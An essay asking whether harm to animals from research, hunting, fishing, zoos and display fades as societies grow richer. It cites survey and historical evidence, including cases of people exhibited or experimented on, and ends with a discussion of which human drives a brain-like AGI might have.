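In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. The same month, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would put more money into methods that use human cells and computer models. The campaign group Rise for Animals says that laboratory use of monkeys still rose in 2025, despite federal calls to reduce it. The European Commission promised in 2023 to draw up a roadmap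 for ending animal tests of chemicals, after more than 1.2 million people signed a petition.

Most of these plans concern tests that regulators require, because a regulator can decide to accept a different test. Basic research rarely has such a substitute. A toxicologist who wants to know whether a chemical is safe can use any reliable method, but someone who wants to know how a mouse finds its way home needs a mouse. The one part of the British plan that affects basic research aims to end licences for the forced swim test as a model of depression, in which a researcher puts a mouse in deep water with no way out. Laboratories reported 93 forced swims in 2025, but 53 of those were for a different test, which measures memory. Basic research as a whole accounted for about 710,000 procedures.

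### Better methods or moral concern?

Better methods can reduce animal use. Between 2018 and 2023, animal use in Europe fell by 40% in tests for fever-causing contaminants, 30% in tests of skin irritation and 85% in safety tests of food and animal feed, all areas in which regulators had adopted alternatives. Animal testing of industrial chemicals rose over the same period.

The existence of alternative methods doesn't explain why anyone looked for them. *Figuring the 'cynical scientist' in British animal science* (Holmes and Friese, 2023) describes how accusations of callousness forced British scientists to accept regulation after a royal commission in 1875, long before they could use cell cultures instead. In 1998, Britain also banned testing cosmetics on animals for consumer safety, before scientists had replaced all of the tests. Most people could easily accept that ban because new cosmetics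 matter less to them than new medicines.

In the ascites method of making antibodies, technicians grow antibody-producing tumour cells in a mouse's abdomen, which fills with fluid. Laboratories have a good alternative that uses no animals, and Britain reported no use of the ascites method in 2025. The EU and Norway reported almost 36,000 uses in 2023, nearly all of them in France, and 95% of the uses caused severe suffering. The alternative was available in both places, so the difference must come from rules, costs or habits.

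New methods can also increase animal use. The number of animal procedures in Britain fell from 1987 to 2001, then rose to a peak in 2015, largely because genetic engineering had made mice much more useful. There is no sign that the British public cared less about animals during the rise. The Royal Society of Biology warns in *2024 national statistics on the use of animals in science released* (2025) that the recent decline may partly reflect changes in funding and research priorities.

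Europe recorded 30% fewer uses of animals in basic research in 2023 than in 2018. About 60% of that drop was in the category of animal behaviour and biology, while uses for the preservation of species rose by almost half a million. Some countries may have moved large fish studies from the first category to the second. Without the behaviour category, basic research uses fell by 16%.

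## Do these harms fade as societies grow richer?

Growing wealth can both increase and reduce harm to animals. It pays for hunts, zoos and laboratories, but it may also change what people want to do with animals. Britain banned bear-baiting while it was industrialising and growing rich, which gives some support to the idea that people harm animals less once they have enough to live on.

Harm to animals can rise for a long time even as a society's attitudes become steadily kinder, because growing wealth lets more people take part. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of people can afford a sport that harms animals and half of them want to take part, so 5% do. Economic growth then raises the share who can afford it to 20%, while the share of them who want to take part falls to 30%. Participation rises to 6%. If the two shares later reach 25% and 16%, participation drops to 4%.

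### Wildlife values in the United States

A group led by Michael Manfredo and Tara Teel at Colorado State University has gathered the most detailed evidence on attitudes. For *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020), they surveyed 43,949 residents of all 50 US states in 2017 and 2018, by post and through email panels. People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some measured domination, the belief that wildlife is mainly for people to use. One of these was that research on wildlife is acceptable even if it harms or kills some animals. Other statements measured mutualism, the belief that wild animals belong to one's own community and deserve care, such as "I view all living things as part of one big family".

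An average above 4.5 counted as high, which gave four types of people. The national shares come from Faunalytics' *Exploring Wild Animal Values In The U.S.*

| | Low mutualism | High mutualism |
|---|---|---|
| High domination | Traditionalists, 28% | Pluralists, 21% |
| Low domination | Distanced, 15% | Mutualists, 35% |

States with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers had more mutualists and fewer traditionalists. States with many mutualists also had fewer hunters and less support for killing wolves. Where about 40% of residents were mutualists, fewer than 5% had hunted in the past year.

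The sample is large, but few people who received the postal survey answered it. The response rate in Rhode Island was 6.9% (Dietsch, Don Carlos and colleagues, 2018, *Rhode Island State Report*). The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity and participation in hunting and fishing. The weighting would not correct the results if people fond of animals were more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them.

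Values have also changed over time. *Social value shift in favour of biodiversity conservation in the United States* (2020) compares 19 western states in 2004 and 2018. The share of mutualists rose in 17 of them, for instance from 38% to 48% in California, and the share of traditionalists fell in 17, though some of these changes were within the margin of error. Younger people replacing older ones can't fully explain the rise in mutualism, because it also occurred within generations, including an increase from 26% to 32% among baby boomers.

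It is much less clear that money caused the change. When the researchers compared the 19 states by both urbanisation and economic output, a state with a 10-percentage-point higher share of city dwellers had about a 6-point higher share of mutualists, while output made no clear difference. They warn against relying on an analysis of only 19 states.

A pattern among states may also not hold among individuals. In Rhode Island, 40% of traditionalists had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 17% of mutualists. Age probably explains part of this difference, since 57% of the traditionalists were 55 or older, compared with 30% of the mutualists. The sample also included only about 90 traditionalists. In Washington State, however, richer people leaned towards mutualism. Living in a rich, urban state may affect people's views more than their own income does.

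*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* offers an explanation. As people became richer and moved to cities, they no longer depended on wild animals for food or had to fear them. They met animals mainly as pets and on screens, often with human personalities, and began to think of them as fellow beings. The survey supports the last part of this explanation better than the first. *How anthropomorphism is changing the social context of modern wildlife conservation* (Manfredo, Urquiza-Haas and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw human traits in animals were much more likely to be mutualists. But among individuals, income, education and city life were only weakly related to seeing such traits. Among states, the relationship was moderate.

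Even if the explanation is right, fondness for animals does not prevent every kind of harm. The researchers note that national park visitors who feel close to wildlife may try to approach it, which endangers both the visitors and the animals. People may also visit zoos because they are fond of animals.

### The animal welfare Kuznets curve

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists later applied this inverted U to pollution. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, asked whether harm to animals follows the same path. In its simplest form the curve is

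*H* = *a* + *bY* − *cY*²,

where *H* is harm, *Y* is income per person, and *b* and *c* are positive. Harm peaks when income reaches *b*/2*c*. The existence of a peak is therefore only half the question, because a peak at an income that hardly any country has reached would be little help to animals.

Frank found mixed evidence across farming, laboratories, pets and the fur industry. Some measures of harm had peaked and begun to fall, while others showed no sign of peaking. The evidence of a decline was strongest for pets, according to Holst and Martens in *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, but it came only from American data. Frank suggested that people worry most about the animals they are emotionally attached to.

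Most later tests have concerned food. In Finland, Lombardini and three colleagues found no peak in the number of farm animals slaughtered between 1975 and 2008, although income per person roughly doubled. Olsson and Alexandrie used data from 155 countries and found that the time farmed animals spend in agriculture, per human inhabitant, rises with income but more slowly in rich countries, and may eventually fall. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) gives a clearer result for 79 countries between 1991 and 2018. Consumption of animal protein peaked at an income of about $43,000 to $45,000 per person, around the top tenth of incomes in the data.

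This is fair evidence for a curve in diet, but weak evidence about sport and display. In the model behind the 2025 study, each extra helping of meat gives less pleasure than the last, and large amounts damage health. So people who can afford as much meat as they like have reasons to limit it besides concern for animals. The desire for prestige and curiosity have no such limit, and a hunter with one trophy may want a second more than someone with none wants a first.

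Laboratory research is more relevant to the question. Michael Morris compared high-income European countries in 2013 and found that richer ones experimented on more animals, according to Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality*. The rise began to level off at the highest incomes only for cats and dogs. That exception fits Frank's suggestion about attachment, and the overall rise fits the fact that research is expensive. Morris found that income equality predicted better treatment of animals more reliably than income did.

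### Trophies, zoos, blood sports and laboratories

For the other practices, the evidence is mostly a few national trends, with no comparison of many countries at different income levels. These trends differ a good deal.

| Practice | What has happened in rich countries | Has harm fallen with rising income? |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy hunting | The United States is the largest importer of trophies, and few governments have banned imports | No clear sign of it |
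| Captive display | Zoos now breed most of their mammals instead of catching them, but some kill healthy surplus animals | Harm from capture has fallen; the rest is uncertain |
| Blood sports | Britain banned baiting in 1835 and hunting with hounds in the 2000s; Spain still protects bullfighting | Often, but at very different incomes |
| Laboratory use | British procedures fell after 1987, rose from 2001 to 2015 and by 2025 had fallen to their lowest total under the current law, which dates from 1986 | It has gone both ways |

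Of these harms, only blood sports come close to fading as societies grow richer. Even for blood sports, income explains little about the timing, because Britain banned bull-baiting when it was far poorer than Spain is now, and Spain still allows bullfighting.

The share of American men who hunt fell from 13% in 1990 to 9% in 2016, while interest in watching wildlife grew, according to WellBeing International's *Attitudes to Wildlife* (2019). But many of these men hunt for meat, so we can infer little from this decline about trophy hunters, who are fewer and usually richer.

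### Recreational fishing

Angling involves more people than trophy hunting, and far more animals. Arlinghaus, Tillner and Bork (2015), in *Explaining participation rates in recreational fishing across industrialised countries*, estimated that 10.5% of people in 27 industrialised countries, about 118 million, fish for recreation. The United Nations' *Recreational fishing* gives a newer estimate of about 140 million for North America, Europe and Oceania. In Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, more than 40% of people fish for recreation.

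Fishing follows the inverted U better than most practices. Arlinghaus and colleagues argue that wealth first gives people the time and money to fish for pleasure, so interest rises sharply as a country develops. Among industrialised countries, participation declines as income and population density rise. It also declines as unemployment rises, which suggests some people who would like to fish can't afford to. In China, recreational fishing is the fastest-growing part of the fishing sector. If other developing countries follow, the worldwide total could grow for decades while participation in the richest countries shrinks.

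Nobody knows how many fish anglers catch. In 2004 the biologists Steven Cooke and Ian Cowx scaled up Canadian figures and estimated that anglers worldwide catch about 47 billion fish a year and release nearly two-thirds of them. A year later, Aaron Bartholomew and James Bohnsack reviewed 274 estimates of the share of released fish that die, and found a median of 11% and an average of 18%. Together these figures would imply that three to five billion released fish die each year. This estimate is rough, because Canadians may not be typical anglers and the death rate varies enormously with the species, the hook and the depth of the water.

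Catch and release is an unusually clear case of harm without material need, because the angler doesn't keep the fish to eat. Its defenders reply that releasing a fish is better for it than eating it, that the practice keeps stocks healthy, and that anglers have often been the first to fight water pollution. They also note that scientists still disagree about whether a hooked fish feels pain as a mammal would. These are good reasons to release a fish that is already hooked, but weaker reasons to hook one with no intention of eating it. German authorities generally treat fishing without that intention as a breach of animal welfare law, because in Germany catching a fish is justified by eating it.

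### Rearing birds to shoot

Game-bird shooting in Britain is a stronger counterexample to the idea that harm from sport fades with wealth. Gamekeepers rear pheasants and red-legged partridges, move them to pens in woods or on farmland in summer, and let them out for people to shoot in autumn and winter. Only about 15% are alive when the season ends. Foxes, disease and traffic kill many of the birds that are not shot.

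Estimates of the number of gamebirds released in the UK vary widely. Madden (2021), in *How many gamebirds are released in the UK each year?*, tried 12 ways of counting them and attributed the uncertainty to light regulation.

| Source | Birds released each year |
|---|---|
| BASC, a shooting association | 34.9 million |
| Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust (GWCT), a research charity | 42 to 62 million |
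| BirdGuides, for 2018 | 61.2 million |

BASC says the higher figures rest on unreliable extrapolation, though it has an interest in a low figure. GWCT's range combines 35 to 48 million pheasants with 7 to 14 million partridges. BirdGuides' *Non-native gamebirds comprise half of wild avian biomass in Britain* reports that in August, just after the releases, the two species together weigh about as much as all the other wild birds in the country.

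There is less dispute that gamebird releases have increased. Harper (2019), writing for the bird charity RSPB in *Association between gamebird releases and generalist predators*, put the increase since the 1970s at tenfold. Over those decades Britain became much richer and banned hunting with hounds, but greatly expanded gamebird shooting.

Shooters have a serious defence. Estates that earn money from shooting keep woods and hedges that they might otherwise clear, which benefits other wildlife. People eat many of the birds, and a pheasant has a freer life than a factory-farmed chicken. But shooting is an expensive way to produce poultry. Shooters pay mainly for the day out, and the birds would not exist without that demand.

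### Religion, law, campaigns and substitutes

Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides wealth, including religion and history, so it is hard to say what reduces harm. Manfredo, Teel and colleagues (2026), in *Enduring cultural legacies affect Euro-American wildlife values*, surveyed 18,477 people in 33 countries and found that mutualism prevails in Latin America, while domination is more common in the richer countries of North America. If income were the main influence, the pattern should be the reverse. They link the difference to whether the colonisers were Catholic or Protestant, and to how well their beliefs fitted those of Indigenous peoples. Values also vary with ethnic background within the United States, where 33% of white respondents were traditionalists, about twice the share among Hispanic and Asian respondents.

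Democracy and campaigning seem to matter more than income for official policy on animals. Holst and Martens compared 48 countries using an index that grades animal protection from A to G. Each extra point on a 21-point scale of democracy raised a country's odds of a better grade by 44%, and each doubling in the density of animal protection groups raised them by 91%. Income per person had no significant effect after they controlled for these two factors.

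Wealth may still matter. Richer countries had many more animal protection groups (correlation 0.72), so wealth may work partly by giving people the time and money to campaign. Comparing countries with the same number of groups would hide that effect. Holst and Martens also caution that a sample as small as 48 could miss a real effect. Their index measures policies, which may be poorly enforced.

Campaigners may succeed without changing many minds, by organising people who already care. In *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues (2017) argue that deliberate attempts to shift values rarely work, because values change mainly when living conditions do. Campaigns can also provoke opponents. *Values, trust, and cultural backlash in conservation governance* describes how American ballot initiatives to protect hunting rights increased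 between 1990 and 2016.

Harm can also fall without any increase in sympathy when a substitute is cheap and just as good. Television and football gave people alternatives to cockfights, and cell cultures replaced some tests on animals. Urbanisation is the hardest factor to separate from the rest, because city dwellers have more substitutes, less land to hunt on and less contact with wild animals.

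### Wealth and competition for status

The evidence suggests that wealth alone does not end cruelty. Some harms have declined in rich countries, usually with help from laws, campaigners or new pastimes. Others have grown because more people could afford them. But wealth does not make people harmful either, since most rich people never shoot a lion or a pheasant.

Even the very rich are an imperfect test of what an agent with no unmet needs would do. They have plenty of food and shelter, but they still care about how they compare with other people, and economic growth cannot satisfy that. If everyone's income doubles, nobody moves up the ranking. Growth may even make the competition more expensive. A purchase signals wealth only while people who aren't rich can't easily afford it, so once an ordinary salary will pay for a deer hunt, someone who wants to look rich has to hunt a rarer animal.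 Curiosity is also hard to satisfy, because answering one question tends to raise others, and a richer society can afford to pursue more of them.

A rich person can also gain status by protecting animals. Buying a forest and leaving its wildlife alone costs at least as much as a hunting safari and proves wealth equally well. Which one brings more admiration depends on the audience, and the American surveys suggest that fewer people now admire the safari. In Britain, enough people have apparently admired a day's pheasant shooting to support a tenfold increase.

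## Have curiosity and display harmed people too?

Curiosity and the wish for display have also led museums, zoos and government doctors in the United States, already one of the richest countries in the world, to harm people. This implies that people don't cage and experiment on animals only because animals belong to other species. These cases matter for the comparison with AGI because they show that such motives can lead people to harm victims who can talk, argue and refuse.

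### Ota Benga at the Bronx Zoo

Ota Benga was a Mbuti man, from one of the Central African peoples whom Europeans called pygmies. Soldiers of the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, killed his wife and children, and slave traders later captured him. In 1904 Samuel Verner, an American hired by the St Louis World's Fair to bring back pygmies, bought Benga for a pound of salt and a bolt of cloth. After the fair Benga went back to the Congo with Verner, then returned with him to the United States, apparently by choice. But Benga left no written account. According to Publishers Weekly's *Spectacle*, a review of Pamela Newkirk's biography of him, the surviving records come from people who were complicit in displaying him.

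By 1906 Verner was in debt. He sold his animals to the Bronx Zoo and made Benga's stay there part of the deal, according to American Heritage. At first Benga wore ordinary clothes and helped feed the primates. According to a radio documentary on WUSF (2006), visitors began coming to watch him instead of the animals, which gave the zoo's director, William Hornaday, the idea of an exhibition. Hornaday had earlier tried to keep the killing of forty rhinos out of the newspapers.

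On 8 September visitors found Benga in the Monkey House, where he shared a cage with an orangutan. Sax (2015) writes in *The Cost of Human Exceptionalism* that bones were scattered around the enclosure to suggest he was a cannibal. A sign gave his height and weight and said that the zoo would exhibit him every afternoon that month. As many as 500 people at a time crowded around the cage, according to The Guardian's *The man who was caged in a zoo* (2015). Verner needed money, but the visitors came only out of curiosity.

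Hornaday defended the display as an ethnological exhibit. Madison Grant, the zoological society's secretary and later a leading eugenicist, supported him. A *New York Times* editorial called it absurd to lament Benga's humiliation, since pygmies were "very low in the human scale".

Black ministers held an emergency meeting in Harlem on 10 September. One of them, James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, said that his race was "depressed enough, without exhibiting one of us with the apes". He also objected that the exhibit promoted Darwin's theory of evolution. The mayor refused to see the ministers.

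The zoo soon stopped showing Benga in the cage but let him walk around the grounds, where crowds followed and prodded him. He fought back and shot arrows at visitors who mocked him. On 28 September he moved to Gordon's orphanage. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo today, credits the ministers' outrage with ending the display (*Understanding Our History*, 2020). Benga's resistance probably helped too, by making him difficult to keep.

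Benga later worked in a tobacco factory in Virginia and hoped to go home, but the First World War stopped passenger ships to the Congo. He killed himself in 1916. Hornaday remained director until 1926, and WCS apologised in 2020.

### Minik and the American Museum of Natural History

In 1897 the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from north-west Greenland to New York, including a hunter called Qisuk and his son Minik, who was about seven. Franz Boas, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, had asked for only one Inuk to study over the winter. Peary relied on publicity to pay for his expeditions, and thousands of people visited his ship to see the Inuit. Minik later recalled that Peary had promised them warm homes, guns and knives.

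The museum housed the group in its basement. Within months Qisuk and three others had died of tuberculosis. A fifth went home, leaving Minik alone in New York.

The museum wanted Qisuk's skeleton. Staff hid this from Minik by staging a funeral on the museum's grounds and burying a log wrapped in fur. They then had the bones cleaned for the collection, and an anthropologist published a description of Qisuk's brain.

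Few people objected in 1897. The protest came about ten years later, mainly from Minik, after he learned the truth and newspapers took up his story. He asked for his father's body, and the museum refused. Boas defended the false funeral as a way of sparing the boy distress. Minik went back to Greenland but later returned to the United States, where he died of influenza in 1918. The museum sent the remains of Qisuk and the other three to Greenland for burial in 1993.

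The best defence of the museum's research is that anthropologists expected Inuit culture to disappear and wanted to record it before it did. Boas became the best-known scientific opponent of the idea that some races are inferior, so contempt for the Inuit probably doesn't explain what he did. He seems to have been curious, and to have cared more about the knowledge than about the people who supplied it.

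Even people who agreed to go on show could be harmed. In 1880 Abraham Ulrikab, an Inuk from Labrador, joined one of Carl Hagenbeck's touring exhibitions with his family and four other Inuit. Nobody had vaccinated them against smallpox in time, and all eight had died by the following January.

### The syphilis experiments in Guatemala

In 1946 the US Public Health Service sent a 31-year-old doctor, John Cutler, to Guatemala to study the prevention of syphilis and gonorrhoea. The medical need was real. During the Second World War one American expert had expected the armed forces to lose seven million days of service a year to gonorrhoea. Cutler planned to have prisoners sleep with infected sex workers, then test whether a new chemical wash protected the prisoners.

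He never carried out that test in the prison, according to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *Ethically Impossible* (2011). Instead, in 1947 and 1948 his team deliberately exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, another sexually transmitted disease. Most were soldiers, prisoners and psychiatric patients. The surviving records show some treatment for only 678 of them and contain no sign that the prisoners or patients consented. Eighty-three people died during the experiments, though it is unclear how many deaths the experiments caused. Cutler attributed most of them to tuberculosis.

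One of the psychiatric patients, whom the Presidential Commission calls Berta, was injected with syphilis in her arm and left untreated for three months. On the day Cutler noted that she seemed about to die, he put gonorrhoeal pus in her eyes and infected her with syphilis again. She died four days later.

Sex and simple contact infected too few people for a good test of prevention, so the team began scraping patients' skin before applying the bacteria. Cutler's superior, John Mahoney, objected that this was too unlike natural infection to show whether a wash worked. Cutler replied that even if the research on prevention failed, they could study syphilis in people as "pure science", as another researcher had studied it in rabbits. He may have said this partly to keep his funding, since Mahoney had just warned him that the project would be hard to justify. But the team did go on to study questions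 that had little to do with prevention, and infected one patient mainly to get a good photograph of the sore.

The same doctors had treated their subjects very differently at home. In 1943 and 1944, Cutler and Mahoney tried, with little success, to find a reliable way of infecting prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea. The 241 men had volunteered after the researchers explained the risks, and each received $100. In Guatemala, a colleague advised Cutler that Indigenous prisoners were "only confused by explanations". Another colleague reported that the US Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, had said with a twinkle in his eye that they couldn't do such an experiment in the United States.

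The Presidential Commission rejected arguments that Cutler's work was defensible because these diseases caused enormous suffering, research ethics was still developing, and Guatemalan officials helped willingly. Its main reason was that Terre Haute showed the doctors already understood consent. In April 1947 the *New York Times* described infecting people with syphilis for research as "ethically impossible". Cutler mentioned the article to Mahoney and urged him to let fewer people know about the work.

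A study in Tuskegee, Alabama, lasted much longer, from 1932 to 1972. The Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis to learn how the disease progressed without treatment. Doctors told the men they were getting free care for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Cutler became one of the study's leading researchers in the 1950s. Unlike the Guatemala experiments, the study was not kept secret from other doctors, who could read its results in medical journals.

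### Motives and victims

Curiosity was never the only motive in these cases.

| Case | Curiosity or display | Medical need | Money or career | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ota Benga | Visitors wanted to look at him | None | Verner had debts, and the zoo wanted crowds | Defenders ranked pygmies close to apes |
| Minik and Qisuk | Scientists wanted to study Inuit bodies and customs | None | Peary needed publicity | The museum kept an Inuk's body without asking his son |
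| Guatemala | Cutler wanted to study syphilis as "pure science" | Strong at first, then weaker | Cutler had to keep the project funded | Doctors thought Indigenous people needed no explanation |
| Tuskegee | Doctors wanted to see the whole course of the disease | Very weak once penicillin was available | Researchers built careers on the study | Doctors believed syphilis affected Black people differently |

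Racism explains who the victims were better than it explains why people wanted to look at them or study them. White people could be victims too if they had little power. From the 1950s, for example, researchers at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, gave hepatitis to children with learning disabilities. Their parents had signed consent forms, but for some, agreeing was one of the few ways to get their child a place there.

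The victims all had low status and nobody powerful to protect them. Benga was far from home, Minik was an orphan, and Cutler's patients could not leave the asylum. Researchers and showmen also treated them as specimens. The sign on Benga's cage listed his measurements like a label for an animal, and Cutler compared his patients with rabbits. The Guatemalans, like Harry Harlow's monkeys, were useful to researchers because they resembled the people the research was meant to help.

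Unlike animals, the victims could say no, but at first this did little to protect them. In the Guatemalan prison, men objected so strongly to giving blood that they disrupted the research. Cutler later wrote that he moved most of the work to the asylum as the prison became "less attractive". The Presidential Commission notes that he had started infecting asylum patients only three days after he began in the prison, so this was not his only reason. Still, the prisoners' protests seem to have shifted some of the harm to people less able to resist. One psychiatric patient ran from the room during a procedure, and staff took several hours to find him.

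Protest worked better for Benga than for Minik because Gordon had allies, access to newspapers and somewhere for Benga to live. Newspapers supported Minik too, but the museum could safely ignore them.

### Consent rules and how governments enforce them

In August 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, for experiments on people. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is essential. The American Medical Association had adopted a similar rule in December 1946. Even so, Cutler's team kept infecting people for another 14 months. The judges had no authority over American research, and few people knew what the team was doing.

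Publicity led to stronger rules. Starting in the mid-1960s, Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained about the Tuskegee study without success. In 1972 he gave the story to a journalist, and the study ended within months. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. American institutions that receive federal money for research on people must now have a review board approve it, and researchers must normally obtain informed consent.

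The government enforces these rules mostly through funding. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal regulators briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. But officials do not always know what they are paying for. The World (2013) reports that when the same presidential commission asked about current studies, the Pentagon took more than seven months to provide details. The commission could not tell how well researchers followed the rules in every study.

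Consent gives people a protection that laboratory animals lack. A review board may approve a painful experiment on a mouse if the benefits seem large enough, but a person can normally refuse to take part in an experiment, whatever the benefits. That right depends on someone being able to punish researchers who ignore it, and people might have no such power over a superintelligence.

### Does cruelty to animals spread to people?

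The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties *to* animals, because animals cannot reason, but that they do have duties *regarding* them. His argument, from his lectures and *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals behave in ways that resemble human behaviour, and their suffering arouses our sympathy.
2. Cruelty to animals dulls that sympathy.
3. We need the same sympathy to treat people well.
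4. So we owe it to other people, and to ourselves, not to be cruel to animals.

Kant accepted animal experiments with a worthwhile purpose, but he condemned cruelty for sport. He also condemned painful experiments done for mere speculation when there was another way to reach the same end.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the second and third steps in 1974. He asked why harming animals, if it were acceptable in itself, would make someone who understood the difference between animals and people more likely to harm people. He also asked whether butchers commit more murders.

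Arnold Arluke and three colleagues (1999) ran one of the best-known tests of the link between animal abuse and violence. They took 153 people whom a Massachusetts animal welfare society had prosecuted for cruelty, and compared their criminal records with those of 153 neighbours of the same sex and similar age. 37% of the animal abusers had a record of violent crime, compared with 7% of the neighbours. But the abusers were also about four times as likely to have committed property crimes. The animal abuse came after the other crimes as often as before them, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people start by hurting animals and move on to humans. Arluke and his colleagues concluded that some people simply break many kinds of rules.

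Later reviews found a weaker link. In 2009 Emily Patterson-Kane and Heather Piper combined about two dozen reports and found a history of animal abuse in 35% of extremely violent men and 37% of other men. Patterson-Kane's later analysis of 15 studies with control groups found rates of 34% and 21%, so the odds of past animal abuse were about twice as high among violent offenders. Glenn Walters's 2013 meta-analysis found that animal cruelty was related to non-violent crime about as closely as to violent crime.

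Animal abuse is a poor predictor of serious violence, even if animal abusers have twice the odds of being violent. Suppose 100 men in 10,000 are seriously violent. By Patterson-Kane's later figures, 34 of them would have abused animals, but so would 2,079 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 2% of the animal abusers would be seriously violent. The studies also define abuse in different ways, and many rely on offenders' memories of childhood.

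This evidence doesn't test Kant's argument very well, because it concerns cruelty that society condemns. A boy who tortures a cat is already defying other people, while a matador or a physiologist is doing something that colleagues admire. The closest evidence on accepted killing is a 2009 study by Amy Fitzgerald, Linda Kalof and Thomas Dietz. They found more arrests for violent crime in American counties with more slaughterhouse workers, but did not find this increase with comparable industries. Their data covered counties, not individuals, so they could not show that the workers committed the crimes.

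Kindness to animals doesn't reliably extend to people either. Nazi Germany passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, and its doctors later carried out lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners.

### Does likening people to animals make harm easier?

Dehumanisation means seeing someone as less than a person, so that sympathy is weak or absent. In a 1975 experiment, Albert Bandura and his colleagues asked students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were not real. Some students overheard an assistant describe the people as "animalistic" and "rotten", and they chose stronger shocks than students who had heard a neutral or favourable description. But "rotten" is an insult even without a comparison to animals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that comparison made the difference.

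Phillip Goff, Jennifer Eberhardt and their colleagues (2008) tested the comparison with apes that Benga's exhibitors had used. They flashed words about apes or big cats too quickly for white students to notice, then showed the students a video of police beating a suspect. Students shown the ape words thought the beating more justified, but only if they believed that the suspect was Black. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many other effects of such hidden cues, so this result is weak evidence without independent replication.

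The effect of dehumanising victims may also depend on the reason for the harm. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported in 2017 that it made people more willing to hurt victims for practical gain, such as money. It did not make people more willing to hurt someone they thought deserved it, perhaps because punishment makes sense only if the victim can understand it. Harm done for research is closer to harm for practical gain, since the researcher has no grievance against the subject.

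Harriet Over and Florence Enock doubt that people usually see their victims as less human. Earlier studies had found that people attribute more distinctively human qualities to their own group than to other groups, but most of those qualities were pleasant. When Over, Enock and their colleagues included unpleasant human qualities in 2021, people attributed more of these to the groups they disliked. In later experiments, Enock and Over found that animal slurs against an invented political group made people more willing to harm it, but mainly by making the group seem less likeable.

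Cutler's letters fit this more sceptical view. He knew his patients were human, since he wanted to learn how syphilis affects humans. It was enough for him to believe that he did not need their permission.

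## Which human drives would a humanlike AGI have?

A humanlike AGI need not have every human motive. One with human curiosity but no sympathy would be far more dangerous than one with both. Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed account of which drives an AGI might have. He is a physicist by training and works at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build brain-like AGI.

### The learning part and the steering part of the brain

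*Two subsystems* (last revised in 2026), a chapter of Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI, divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of its volume, including the cortex, belongs to a Learning Subsystem that starts out knowing nothing. Early in life this subsystem produces useless output, such as random twitches, but it improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem whose circuits come from the genes.

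The steering part can act on its own. A mouse apparently has a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. But one of the steering part's main jobs is to send reward signals to the learning part. If a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, the squirrel and the human will end up wanting very different things, even with fairly similar learning systems.

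In this account, an innate drive is a circuit in the steering part that produces reward or punishment, whereas people learn their goals. Nobody is born with a drive to get out of debt, for example, because the steering part contains no concept of debt. People learn what debt is, associate it with things that feel bad, and come to want to be rid of it.

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex in order to build AI, has argued that a machine copy of the cortex would not be dangerous because the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes agrees that it has none, but replies that a useful AGI would also need a steering part, and that the AGI's safety would depend on what programmers put in that part.

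Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain" theory, a discredited idea that evolution stacked a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one. He rejects that history because even the earliest vertebrates had forerunners of the cortex. He compares species to show that intelligence depends on the learning part. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the learning part, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This supports his view of intelligence, but it doesn't show that all motives come from the other part. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives some support for that claim about motives. It is by another researcher, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific training signals into the brain.

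### Three groups of drives

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AGI's steering part into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a brain-like AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives needed for intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a drive to attend to people, speech and technology | Yes | Yes, at least early in training |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, status seeking, hunger, disgust, awe | Usually | Only if somebody works out how to build them and developers agree to include them |
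| Drives that programmers invent | Increasing a company's bank balance; designing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Curiosity is probably in the first group because a system that learns only from rewards can get stuck when rewards are rare. Researchers had this problem with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Their programs did well only after the researchers gave them something like curiosity.

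But curiosity alone could lead an AGI to spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore thinks it may also need a drive to pay attention to people. Human babies seem to have one, since their brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech. People would be among the first things an AGI with this drive was curious about.

Byrnes thinks an AGI may need innate curiosity only early in training. Once it knows a lot about the world and wants to, say, design a better solar cell, it will look for new information because it has learned that information helps. Programmers could then probably turn the innate drive off, but they might leave it on if the AGI worked well.

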